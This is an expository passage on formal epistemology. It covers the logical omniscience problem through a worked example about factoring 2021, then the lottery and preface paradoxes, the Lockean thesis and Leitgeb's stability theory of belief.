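Anyone can check the equation in three steps: 43 × 40 is 1720, 43 × 7 is 301, and 1720 + 301 is 2021. Finding it takes longer, because to settle the question by division, Ruth would have to try the primes in turn up to the square root of 2021, just under 45. There are fourteen such primes, and 43 is the last.

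The equation holds in every possible world, so it holds in all of Ruth's belief worlds. In a Kripke model she therefore already believes it, and she also believes that 2021 is not prime, although she has just said that it probably is.

### How the truth condition makes believers omniscient

Both halves of logical omniscience follow from the truth condition for B, which makes Bp true when p is true at all the agent's belief worlds. For logical truths:

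1. Suppose that p is true at every world of every model.
2. Then p is true at all the agent's belief worlds at w.
3. So Bp is true at w.

For consequences:

1. Suppose that the agent believes p₁ and p₂ at w, and that q is true wherever both of them are true.
2. Let v be any of her belief worlds at w. Both p₁ and p₂ are true at v, so q is true at v.
3. Since v could have been any of her belief worlds, Bq is true at w.

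The second argument works for any number of premises, and neither argument uses a condition on the accessibility relation.

The equation "2021 = 43 × 47" is not a truth of propositional logic, so a modeller could treat it as a basic sentence, like "It is raining", and make it false at some worlds. But Ruth believes the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and the equation follows from them, so the second half of omniscience applies as soon as the model includes those rules. We can also put the problem into propositional logic. In binary, 43 is 101011 and 47 is 101111, so the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions, one for each digit, describe any pair of numbers of this size. Of the 4,096 possible sets of answers, exactly two describe a pair whose product is 2021, namely 43 and 47 in either order, and an ideal believer already knows which two.

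Wooldridge (1995), in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, accepts omniscience in a theory of perfect believers but not in a model of realistic ones, because their resources are limited. Logicians have proposed many repairs, which differ partly because the problem has several sources, as *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) stresses. Someone may miss a consequence because she lacks a concept, because she has not put two beliefs together, or, like Ruth, because the calculation is long.

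### Explicit belief and situations

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. He modelled implicit belief with possible worlds, as in a Kripke model, and explicit belief with situations, which can make a basic sentence true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes p when p is true in every situation she allows for.

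Suppose Ruth believes a friend who tells her that 43 divides 2021, and she also believes "If 43 divides 2021, then 2021 is not prime". In elementary logic, an "if... then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. So in a situation where "43 divides 2021" is both true and false, and "2021 is not prime" is neither, both premises are true but the conclusion isn't. If Ruth allows for this situation, she explicitly believes the premises without explicitly believing the conclusion. She need not explicitly believe every logical truth either, because "Either 43 divides 2021 or it does not" is not true in a situation where "43 divides 2021" is neither true nor false.

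Explicit belief is still closed under some inferences. If Ruth believes "p, and either q or r", she must also believe "Either p and q, or p and r", and the same goes for any rearrangement of this type, however long. So she can miss one of the simplest inferences, even though she never misses a rearrangement of "and"s and "or"s.

The theory also gives the wrong reason for her failure. In any situation where both premises are true, either 2021 is not prime or "43 divides 2021" is both true and false. So Ruth must explicitly believe that one of these is the case. But people who overlook a conclusion do not usually suspect that a premise is both true and false.

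### Awareness and grasping

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. They also proposed a different repair, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. The modeller assigns each world the set of sentences the agent is aware of there. The agent explicitly believes p when she implicitly believes p and is aware of it.

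The result for Ruth depends on what "aware" means. If it means having the vocabulary, then anyone who is aware of the basic terms is aware of every sentence built from them. Ruth has the concepts of multiplication, 43, 47 and 2021, so she would be aware of the equation. Since she believes it implicitly, she would also believe it explicitly.

Alternatively, the awareness set can be any list of sentences. The modeller can then leave the equation off Ruth's list until she has done the multiplication. This gives the right answer, but only because the modeller chose the list to produce it. The list could equally well include "The bank and the shop are shut" and omit "The shop and the bank are shut". Wooldridge reports the complaint that awareness logic and Levesque's logic are both ad hoc, and adds that in some circumstances agents in these logics still have unreasonable powers of deduction.

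Recent work has mostly refined the vocabulary reading. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, found a flaw in Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. Kubono and Tojo's example is about knowledge, but it works the same way for belief. Two students have to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof is that this angle and another are equal and add up to 60 degrees. One of the students is unaware of the rule about exterior angles, so she never considers what the two angles add up to. But she implicitly knows everything that follows from the geometry she has learned, and she is aware of the sentence "The angle is 30 degrees" because it is in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer.

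Kubono and Tojo's solution is to make her unable to tell apart worlds that differ only in matters she is unaware of. They use three worlds:

| World | Do the angles add up to 60 degrees? | Is the angle 30 degrees? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w (actual) | yes | yes |
| v | no | yes |
| u | no | no |

The second student cannot tell w from v, because they differ only in the sum. Neither student can tell v from u, because without the sum nothing fixes the angle. For the second student, a chain therefore leads from w through v to u, where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she doesn't explicitly know that it is. The first student can tell w from v, so she does explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees. The logic also sensibly weakens negative introspection, so that an agent explicitly knows that she doesn't explicitly know a sentence only if she is aware of that sentence.

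Even so, an agent in this logic knows every logical truth in her vocabulary and everything in her vocabulary that follows from what she explicitly knows. Kubono and Tojo set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but fails to notice a checkmate, and Ruth is in the same position.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo take a similar approach to ignorance in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026). They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England, who died in 1702. William could have a view on whether England could avoid a war with France. But "England can avoid a war with France" is true in the same worlds as "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it cannot", and it would be odd to say that William had a view on the second sentence. They therefore give each sentence a topic as well as a set of worlds.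 An agent is ignorant whether p if she does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some of the worlds she considers possible and false in others.

They also restate omniscience as the claim that someone who is not ignorant of p is not ignorant of anything that follows from p. This claim fails even in ordinary Kripke models, for a reason unrelated to limited reasoning. Nobody is ignorant of whether "It is raining and it is not raining" is true, since everyone can rule it out. But every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the claim would imply that nobody is ignorant of anything, which is false.

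Their own systems block further forms of omniscience for people like William, who lack a concept. But an agent who grasps the topics of two equivalent sentences is ignorant of both or of neither. Ruth grasps every topic in "2021 = 43 × 47", so if the model treats arithmetic as true in every world, she is not ignorant of whether the equation holds.

### Worlds where 2021 is prime

Hintikka's answer to omniscience was to admit worlds that seem possible to the agent but are not logically possible. Veikko Rantala formalised this around 1980. At an impossible world, the modeller assigns truth or falsity to each sentence without regard to its parts. The truth condition for B is unchanged, but some of the agent's belief worlds can now be impossible.

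We can now model Ruth's case by adding an impossible belief world where "2021 is prime" is true and "2021 = 43 × 47" is false. She no longer believes the equation, because it isn't true in all her belief worlds. She also has no view on whether 2021 is prime, because that is true in the added world and false in the others. This seems right for someone who says "probably".

But unrestricted impossible worlds do not force an agent to believe anything. For any list of sentences, there is a world where exactly those sentences are true, and an agent whose only belief world is that one believes exactly those sentences. The theory then does no more than list an agent's beliefs. It can represent Ruth, but it can also represent someone who believes that the bank and the shop are both shut and doesn't believe that the bank is shut.

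### Rules and procedures

Ruth may miss consequences of her beliefs because she has to work them out, so a theory could model that reasoning. In Kurt Konolige's deduction model of 1986, as Wooldridge describes it, an agent has a base set of beliefs and a set of deduction rules. Each rule derives a conclusion from a fixed, finite number of premises. The agent believes whatever she can derive from her base set by applying her rules any number of times. If the rules are incomplete, she is not logically omniscient. For example, an agent without a rule for reasoning by cases may miss conclusions that need it.

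Wooldridge objects that this is still too strong for believers with limited resources. Ruth, for example, can multiply, so her rules must be sufficient for multiplication. Since she can apply them any number of times, her beliefs include 43 × 47 = 2021 and the product of every pair of hundred-digit numbers. If we remove a rule to prevent this, she can no longer multiply.

Wooldridge's own model describes what an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs. He designed it for the stored beliefs of AI systems and makes no claims about people, but we can apply it to Ruth. An observer who knows some of her beliefs can infer that she also believes p only if every state she could be in that includes those beliefs also includes p. Ruth could know how to multiply without having multiplied 43 by 47, so the observer cannot infer that she believes the equation. This is correct, but it depends on already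 knowing which states are possible for Ruth, and whoever applies the model has to specify them.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, assume that an agent derives her beliefs from what she has learned by a finite computation, which they leave unspecified. The model's main attraction is that we can reason about someone else's beliefs by running the computation ourselves, if it meets certain conditions. If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, an observer can ask what he would believe in her place and conclude that she expects rain. This method works only if the observer reasons as Mary does. A friend who is quicker at arithmetic than Ruth might imagine himself in her place, notice the factors, and wrongly conclude that she has noticed them too.

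A finite computation has to stop, so Ruth's can stop before it tries 43 as a divisor. Her answers will then depend on the question. She multiplies and says yes if asked "Is 43 × 47 equal to 2021?", but gives up after four divisions if asked "Is 2021 prime?" Anyone who identifies belief with the answers she would give has to say which question determines what she believes.

### Beliefs kept in separate compartments

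The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true, so in a Kripke model he would have had no belief worlds and would have believed everything. Lewis said instead that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him on different occasions. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

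| | Nassau Street | Railway | Parallel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fragment | east–west | east–west | yes |
| Second fragment | north–south | north–south | yes |
| After he noticed | northeast–southwest | northeast–southwest | yes |

Each fragment has its own belief worlds and can satisfy KD45. If we count Lewis as believing whatever he believes in at least one fragment, he believed all three claims without believing their conjunction. Fagin and Halpern had a similar idea in their third logic, where an agent is a "society of minds" with separate and possibly conflicting clusters of beliefs. (Someone may also accept several claims but not their conjunction because the risks of error add up, which has nothing to do with limited reasoning and belongs to the next section.)

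Fragmentation is a good account of people who have not put two beliefs together. But each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so the agent still believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any single belief. Since 2021 = 43 × 47 holds in every world, Ruth believes it in every fragment, however finely we divide her mind.

Stalnaker, who also defended fragmentation, added a second idea to deal with mathematics. On his view, only one proposition is true in every world, and everyone believes it. Ruth lacks the information that the sentence "2021 = 43 × 47" expresses it. This information is about words and symbols, and it could have been otherwise, since people could have used "47" for a different number. The sentence, as people use it there, can therefore be true in some of her belief worlds and false in others.

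The difficulty is that Ruth knows which number each numeral stands for and what "×" means, and these facts together imply that the sentence is true. If they hold in all her belief worlds, the sentence is true in all of them too. Stalnaker can reply that she holds these facts in different fragments, and that calculating brings them together. This reply uses both of his ideas and describes long multiplication rather well. But it requires Ruth's knowledge of simple notation to be scattered across fragments, even though she can explain any part of it when asked.

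### Too clever or incompetent

Here is what the repairs imply about Ruth before she has found the factors, if arithmetic holds in every ordinary possible world:

| Account | Must she already believe the equation? | What must any agent believe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kripke model | yes | every logical truth and every consequence of her beliefs |
| Levesque's situations | no | consequences that hold even when sentences can be both true and false, or neither |
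| Awareness as vocabulary | yes | every logical truth and consequence in her vocabulary |
| Awareness as a list | no | nothing |
| Impossible worlds | no | nothing |
| Deduction rules | yes, if she can multiply | everything her rules can reach |
| Fragments | yes | every logical truth and every consequence of any single belief |

Most of the accounts that excuse Ruth excuse everyone from everything. Levesque's does not, but it excuses the wrong inferences. The others leave her too clever. A simple argument suggests that this is more than bad luck:

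1. Ruth believes the rules of arithmetic.
2. The equation is the last line of a calculation that starts from these rules, and each line follows from earlier ones by an obvious step.
3. A competent reasoner believes whatever follows from her beliefs by an obvious step.
4. So if Ruth is a competent reasoner, she believes the equation.

The argument does not depend on the length of the calculation, so it also applies to numbers with hundreds of digits. If we accept the third premise, Ruth is omniscient about arithmetic. If we reject it, at some point she believes two lines of the calculation but not the next, which seems to make her incompetent.

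The same problem affects attempts to improve impossible worlds by admitting only those that are not obviously impossible. Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2013 that this restriction fails if every sentence must be true or false at every world. If the rules of arithmetic are true at a world, each line of the calculation must be true there too, because its falsity would obviously contradict the lines before it. The equation is therefore also true there.

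In *Impossible Worlds* (2019), Franz Berto and Mark Jago discuss Jago's reply that "obvious" is vague, like "heap". On this view, Ruth does fail to take some obvious step, but it is never determinate which one, so we can never correctly accuse her of overlooking a particular triviality. This explains why such accusations sound wrong. The reply is less convincing if Ruth is using pencil and paper, because she may have written down 1720 and 301 but not yet added them. We can then point to the step she has not taken, and she is not incompetent for that.

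### Reasoning that takes steps

That observation suggests changing the third premise. A competent reasoner can take any obvious step, but doing so takes time and effort. In 1997 Ho Ngoc Duc proposed a logic with an operator for what an agent may come to know after thinking. If she knows p and knows "If p, then q", she need not know q, but she can come to know it by reasoning. Bjerring and Mattias Skipper (2019) gave a version for belief that counts the steps of reasoning.

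This stops the argument, because an agent can take only a limited number of steps. If Ruth can take two, she can work out 1720 and 301 but not their sum. She can take any single step in the calculation, and she fails only because she runs out of steps. We can therefore model her as competent without making her omniscient.

A logic that counts steps of reasoning needs a rule for counting them. The equation 2021 = 43 × 47 has a three-step proof, so if belief meant having a short proof available, Ruth would believe it after very little thought. Her difficulty is finding the proof, and that depends on her method. Dividing by primes in order takes fourteen attempts. But someone who notices that 2021 is 4 less than 2025, the square of 45, can write it as 45² − 2², which is (45 − 2) × (45 + 2), or 43 × 47. The number of steps therefore depends partly on how Ruth searches, so the logic has to include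 a description of her search.

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) models the resources an agent needs to obtain evidence instead of those it needs to make deductions. The formula Fₐp means that an agent with budget a can obtain evidence for p. The budget might be time to watch a stream of data, security clearance to read a database, or battery charge for a robot to explore a building.

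Suppose checking the north room uses 3 units of the robot's charge and checking the south room uses 4. With 5 units available, the robot can find out that the north room is empty or that the south room is, but not both, which would take 7. So closure fails in a realistic way. It need not fail for every kind of resource. If the resource is time spent watching a single stream, observing for four minutes includes observing for three, so the robot gets both pieces of evidence in the longer of the two times.

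Majer and colleagues also define belief relative to two budgets, one for finding evidence for a claim and one for finding evidence against it. When both budgets are small, an agent believes a claim if supporting evidence is easy to find and refuting evidence is not. They suggest this as a model of how unsubstantiated claims spread on social networks.

However, deduction from a single piece of evidence requires no extra budget, so if q follows from p, any budget that is enough for p is enough for q. Majer and colleagues mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason not to assume that logical truths require no budget. But their rules imply that all logical truths require the same budget, since each of them follows from any evidence. A budget that is enough to establish "It is raining or it is not" is enough for any logical theorem, however hard it is to prove, and for Ruth's equation too if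 arithmetic is true at every state in the model.

### Credences for unproved claims

Ruth said that 2021 was *probably* prime, and the repairs so far have ignored that word. Probability theory in its usual form does not help, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. But her hedge was reasonable. There are 359 whole numbers from 1850 to 2208, of which 46 are prime. Suppose that Ruth treats 2021 as a typical member of this group and rules out divisors in order:

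| What she has ruled out | Numbers left from 1850 to 2208 | Share that are prime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 359 | 13% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 95 | 48% |
| every prime up to 41 | 47 | 98% |

After thirteen divisions, she should be almost certain that 2021 is prime, because it is the only number in the range that passes all thirteen tests without being prime. The fourteenth division then lowers her credence to 0. She reasoned well throughout, although for most of that time she was growing more confident in a claim that is false in every possible world.

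*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a general theory of such credences. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic, including unproved conjectures, and revises them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain the idea with a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. If its credence in "2021 is prime" is 50% today, anyone can trade that share with it for 50 cents.

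The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power and a limited amount at risk can make unlimited profits from it over time. The trader's strategy must run in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time does not grow too fast as the days go by. Suppose the reasoner kept selling shares in "n is not prime" for 60 cents as n ran through larger and larger even numbers. A trader who noticed the pattern could buy one share each day and gain 40 cents on each. To prevent this, the reasoner has to raise its price for such sentences towards $1, and it may do so long before it has examined each number. Where a quick trader can detect no pattern, as perhaps with the distant digits of π, the reasoner can do no better than match the frequencies, with a credence of about 10% that a given digit is 7.

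The criterion thus replaces closure as the standard of competence. A logical inductor can fail to believe a consequence of what it has proved, but it cannot forever repeat a mistake that an efficient trader could exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also comes to trust its own reasoning and to have accurate beliefs about its current credences.

These guarantees concern the long run. They do not limit how long an inductor can take to get any single sentence right, so it could have a high credence that 2021 is prime for a very long time. In the meantime its credences can be incoherent, as those of trained AI systems often are. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. It shows that a reasoner can meet a demanding standard of rationality without being omniscient, but it is little help to someone who has to decide soon whether 2021 is prime.

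### How hard the ideal believer's task is

The limits these theories describe apply to computers as well as people. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses set out the main results in a 1992 survey. These results concern satisfiability, which is whether a sentence is true at some world of some model. Anyone who can decide this can also decide whether q follows from p, by checking whether "p and not q" is satisfiable.

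| Logic | Complexity of satisfiability |
| --- | --- |
| Propositional logic, no beliefs | NP-complete |
| KD45, one agent | NP-complete |
| KD45, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| KD45, two or more agents, with common belief | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as Ruth can check a factorisation by multiplying. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists think no method solves all of them quickly. PSPACE-complete problems need only a reasonable amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case.

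For one agent, adding beliefs to propositional logic makes the problem no harder in this sense. Positive and negative introspection reduce beliefs about beliefs to simple beliefs, so any satisfiable sentence is true in a model with no more worlds than the sentence has symbols. A computer can check a model of that size quickly. With two agents this reduction fails, because "Anne believes that Sally believes that Anne believes p" has no shorter equivalent. Some sentences then require exponentially many worlds.

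These are worst cases, and adults have no trouble with Sally's marble. But no machine could do everything KD45 attributes to a believer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for deciding what follows from what once the language includes "every" and "some" along with relations such as "divides". Even the simpler problems matter in practice. A common form of encryption relies on the difficulty of factorising numbers with about 600 digits, and a Kripke model in which arithmetic is true at every world cannot represent an eavesdropper who hasn't found the factors.

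The results count against closure as a description of any physical reasoner. Someone could also reject closure as a norm, because no finite mind could meet it, and still accept a weaker norm, such as drawing the consequences that matter for a decision when one can work them out.

### Stalnaker's defence

Stalnaker defends the idealisation in *Inquiry* (1984) and in a 1991 paper by appealing to the role of beliefs, which together with desires explain what people do. A believer acts in ways that would tend to get her what she wants if the world were as she believes it to be. On this view, beliefs differ only in which possibilities they rule out, so two sentences that are true in the same worlds express the same belief. Stalnaker's omniscience therefore follows from his account of what belief is, and is not a simplification that a better theory would remove.

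He also argues that it is no better to say that people believe only the sentences stored in their minds. This excludes too much, since most people believe that there are no elephants in their kitchen without ever having stored that sentence. It also includes too much, since a stored sentence is useless to someone who cannot find it. Lawrence Powers had pointed out that people who can spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter English word that ends in "eny". The word is in their memory, but they have to search for it, just as Ruth has to search for 43. A list of stored sentences therefore leaves out what matters, which is whether the information is available for the task at hand.

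This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that explicit belief is the unidealised notion. It is weaker as a defence of Kripke models, because they leave out availability. If Ruth wants to bet on whether 2021 is prime, we need to know whether she has found its factors. Stalnaker can describe her as uncertain about a sentence, but the modeller then has to decide which sentences she is uncertain about. The set of possible worlds compatible with the arithmetic she has learned does not help with that decision.

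The idealisation does no harm in some uses. Computer scientists often say that a machine in a network "knows" that a message has arrived when the message has arrived in every state of the network compatible with the machine's own state. They are describing the information the machine has, without supposing that it has deduced anything. In this sense, Ruth has all the information she needs about 2021, though she still has ten more divisions to do.

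## The lottery and the preface: full belief and degrees of belief

Ruth missed a consequence of her beliefs because she had not finished the arithmetic. In two paradoxes from the 1960s, the believer knows exactly what follows from her beliefs, yet she seems right not to believe it.

### A thousand tickets and a hundred claims

Lena has a ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Her credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that her ticket will lose is 0.999. If that credence is enough for her to believe that her ticket will lose, she should believe the same about every other ticket, since her credence is the same for each. But together these 1,000 beliefs imply that no ticket will win, and she is certain that one will. Henry Kyburg published this paradox in a 1961 book on probability.

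The second paradox comes from David Makinson, later one of the founders of AGM. As a graduate student in 1964, he read a mathematics textbook whose author took responsibility in the preface for the remaining errors. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), he pointed out that such an author believes every statement in the book. But if readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also has good reason to believe that this one contains at least one false statement.

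Suppose Nora's book makes 100 independent claims, and she is 99% sure of each. Her credence that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. So she should think the book probably contains a mistake, with a credence of about 0.63. With 300 such claims, that credence would be about 0.95.

Frank Ramsey had noticed the same thing in a 1929 manuscript. He wrote that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".

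### The Lockean thesis

Both paradoxes assume that a high enough credence is enough for belief. In 1993 Richard Foley named a precise version of this idea the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke. It holds that an agent believes p if and only if her credence in p is at least *s*, where the threshold *s* is above one half and below 1. With closure and consistency, the thesis leads to a contradiction. Take a threshold of 0.99:

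1. Lena's credence that some ticket will win is 1, so she believes it.
2. For each ticket, her credence that it will lose is 0.999, so she believes that too.
3. By closure, she believes that no ticket will win.
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict consistency.

A higher threshold only calls for a bigger lottery. A threshold of 0.99999, for example, fails with 100,000 tickets.

The preface leads to the same contradiction if the book is long enough. With a threshold of 0.95 and 100 claims, Nora believes each claim but doesn't believe that they are all true, so closure fails. She also doesn't believe that at least one is false, so her beliefs could still all be true. With 300 claims, she does believe that at least one is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true.

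The Lockean thesis preserves much of the logic of belief. If q follows from p alone, q is at least as probable as p, so anyone who believes p also believes q. Nobody can believe both p and not-p, because the two credences add up to 1. The thesis conflicts only with inferences that combine several beliefs. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) use versions of both paradoxes to work out how belief and credence are related. For instance, a lottery can help locate someone's threshold. If she believes that a given ticket will lose when there are 100 tickets but not when there are 50, her threshold is between 0.98 and 0.99.

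### Why belief worlds cannot represent Nora

If Nora believes each claim in her book, then all the claims are true in every one of her belief worlds. If she also believes that at least one of them is false, then at least one is false in every belief world. No world meets both conditions, so she has no belief worlds and therefore believes every proposition.

Changing the accessibility relation would not help, since axiom K holds in every Kripke model. Dividing Nora's mind into fragments, as Lewis did with his beliefs about Princeton, would keep the claims apart, but she has noticed the conflict and stands by all of them at once. A modeller could represent her with a neighbourhood model, which lists the claims an agent believes at each world. Each claim is a set of worlds, and the list can include two claims without their conjunction.

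Ruth's case showed that closure does not always describe what people believe. Nora's case is also a problem for closure as a norm, because more time to think would not change her mind. A perfect logician who relied on fallible sources would have reason to write the same preface.

### Combining a few beliefs at a time

Kyburg responded by giving up closure under conjunction, the principle that whoever believes p and q separately should also believe them together. He called insistence on this principle "conjunctivitis". In 1965 Makinson suggested more tentatively that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He noted the perhaps unwelcome implication that the author must change his beliefs to make the set rational.

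It is hard to see what Nora should change. If she withdraws the preface, she ignores her own record of mistakes. If she deletes claims until she is confident that the rest are all true, little of the book will remain. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recommends that she keep checking until it is no longer worth the trouble. She may then tolerate the inconsistency, because it arises only when a large number of her beliefs are taken together and the drawbacks of removing it would be too great.

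However, an agent who may never combine her beliefs can hardly reason at all. Makinson replies that conjunction is a "lossy" rule, like compressing a photograph, which does little harm if the original is sharp and we don't do it too often. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. For beliefs with a credence of 0.99 each, this gives the following limits:

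| Beliefs combined | Lowest possible credence in all of them | Credence if they are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

A lottery with 100 tickets gives the lowest possible figure in every row. With a threshold of 0.99, then, any 99 beliefs can be true together, and it takes at least 100 to produce a contradiction. This explains why everyday arguments from two or three premises are usually safe even if closure is false.

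It also shows a drawback of giving up closure. Before Nora draws a conclusion from several beliefs, she has to consider how many there are and how sure she is of each, because she can no longer work out what she may conclude from her beliefs alone. If she has to keep track of her credences anyway, one might ask why she needs beliefs as well.

### Only credences, or only certainties

Richard Jeffrey doubted that a theory of rational decision needs the ordinary notion of belief, because he thought credences and preferences were enough. On his view, Nora's credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together is not paradoxical. Anyone who wants to keep full belief then has to show what a theory of rationality would lose without it. Mark Kaplan calls this demand the Bayesian Challenge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*.

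One answer is that people reason differently when they believe something than when they only have a high credence in it. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, imagines two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who can each choose one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he chooses B because it can't do worse than A and might do better. Mack wonders whether it was 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and chooses B because it is probably better. A theory with only credences has no obvious way to describe Sully's reasoning. Jeffrey could reply that Sully is approximating what Mack does, but Weatherson denies this because Sully never considers the possibility that he has the year wrong.

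The opposite answer is to keep belief but require certainty for it. If an agent believes only what she gives credence 1, the paradoxes disappear, because the conjunction of any two claims with credence 1 also has credence 1. Gärdenfors proved that her beliefs also satisfy the AGM postulates when she learns something to which she had given positive probability.

The price is very high. Lena would not believe that her ticket will lose, and Nora would believe nothing in her own book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three objections from Jonathan Roorda:

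- It seems possible to believe fully that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth US president while being less sure of this than that he either was or was not a president.
- Someone with credence 1 in the claim about Fillmore should accept a bet that pays her a dollar if she is right and costs her a million if she is wrong.
- Updating by the usual rules of probability never lowers a credence of 1, so she could never learn that she was mistaken.

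The third objection would apply to Ingrid. If she had been certain that the bird was white, opening the trap would have shown her something she had given probability zero, and the usual rule does not cover that case.

Other philosophers keep a lower threshold and add an exception for cases like the lottery. Igor Douven's version excludes claims that belong to a self-undermining set. Each claim in such a set is above the threshold, but would not be if the agent learned that all the others were true. The claims that each ticket in Lena's lottery will lose form such a set, because if all the other tickets lose, the remaining one must win.

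But the exception excludes far too much, as an example from Kevin Korb shows. Suppose Lena is 99.5% sure that her train is late. For each lottery ticket, consider the claim "Either my train is on time or this ticket loses". All 1,000 claims are above the threshold. Together they imply that her train is on time, because some ticket has to win. Once we add "My train is late", each of the 1,001 claims is false if all the others are true. The exception therefore rules out Lena's belief that her train is late, and the same construction rules out belief in anything she is less than certain of.

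### Stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb developed a theory that keeps closure, consistency and a version of the Lockean thesis. He asks that a belief be stable, so that the agent would still have a credence above one half in it after learning anything compatible with her beliefs. Her belief worlds must therefore form a set that keeps a probability above one half whenever she learns something true in at least one world of the set. If there are finitely many worlds, and we leave out any with credence 0, there is a simple test:

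**A set of worlds is stable if and only if each world in it is more probable than everything outside it combined.**

The test works because it checks the worst case. Of everything the agent could learn that is compatible with the set, what would lower the set's probability most is information that rules out every world in the set except the least probable one, and no world outside it. The set then keeps more than half the probability only if that remaining world is more probable than all the worlds outside the set combined.

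Take Ingrid's four worlds again: s1 (white bird, from Sweden), s2 (white, from elsewhere), s3 (black, from Sweden) and s4 (black, from elsewhere). Suppose that her credences in them before she opens the trap are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05:

| Set | Least probable world in it | Everything outside it | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| s1, s2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes |
| s1, s2, s3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | yes |
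| s1, s2, s3, s4 | 0.05 | 0 | yes |
| s1, s3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |

The four stable sets are the nested spheres that represented Ingrid's plausibility order. Stable sets are always nested, because if neither of two stable sets contained the other, each would contain a world that the other lacks, and each of these two worlds would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible.

Ingrid can take any stable set as her belief worlds, and a smaller set makes her bolder. If she chooses s1 and s2, she believes that the bird is white and has no view on where it comes from. The threshold is the probability of the set, 0.85. Each of the two worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside the set combined, so any claim that is false in s1 or s2 has a probability below 0.85. The claims that reach the threshold are therefore exactly those true in both worlds, so closure holds.

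Most thresholds chosen in advance do not fit so well. With a threshold of 0.7, Ingrid would believe that the bird is white (0.85) and that it is from Sweden (0.7), but not that it is a white bird from Sweden (0.6). Stability theory avoids this by letting the threshold depend on her credences.

The threshold also has to move when she learns something. Suppose that s1 and s2 are her belief worlds, and a colleague says, "The bird is black or it isn't from Sweden." This rules out only s1, so it is compatible with what she believes, and AGM requires her to keep believing that the bird is white. But her credence that it is white falls from 0.85 to 0.25 out of 0.4, or 0.625. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would lose the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fixed-threshold agents violate this AGM postulate in general, although they satisfy Success, Inclusion and Extensionality.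 In stability theory, Ingrid's only belief world is now s2, which is stable because 0.625 is more than 0.375, and her threshold drops to 0.625. (A later section describes attempts to measure stability in language models.)

### How the possibilities are divided

Lena has 1,000 worlds, one for each possible winner, each with probability 0.001. If she leaves out even one, no single world in her set is more probable than everything outside it, so the set is not stable. Only the set of all the worlds is stable, so she believes that some ticket will win but has no view on whether hers will.

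Makinson points out that suspending belief in this way causes practical problems. If a friend is ruining himself by buying tickets, Lena may say nothing because she does not believe that he will lose. A defender of stability theory can reply that her credence of 0.999 is enough reason to warn him, but this reply again relies on credences rather than beliefs.

If Lena asks only whether her own ticket will win, she has two possibilities, that it will lose (probability 0.999) and that it will win (probability 0.001). The first is stable by itself, so she can now believe that her ticket will lose. She has the same evidence and credences as before and has only divided the possibilities differently.

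The same thing happens to Nora, with 100 claims and a credence of 0.99 in each:

| Question | The most she can believe |
| --- | --- |
| Is the first claim true? | It is true. |
| Does the book contain an error? | It contains at least one. |
| How many errors are there? | There is at most one. |
| Which claims are true? | They are not all false. |

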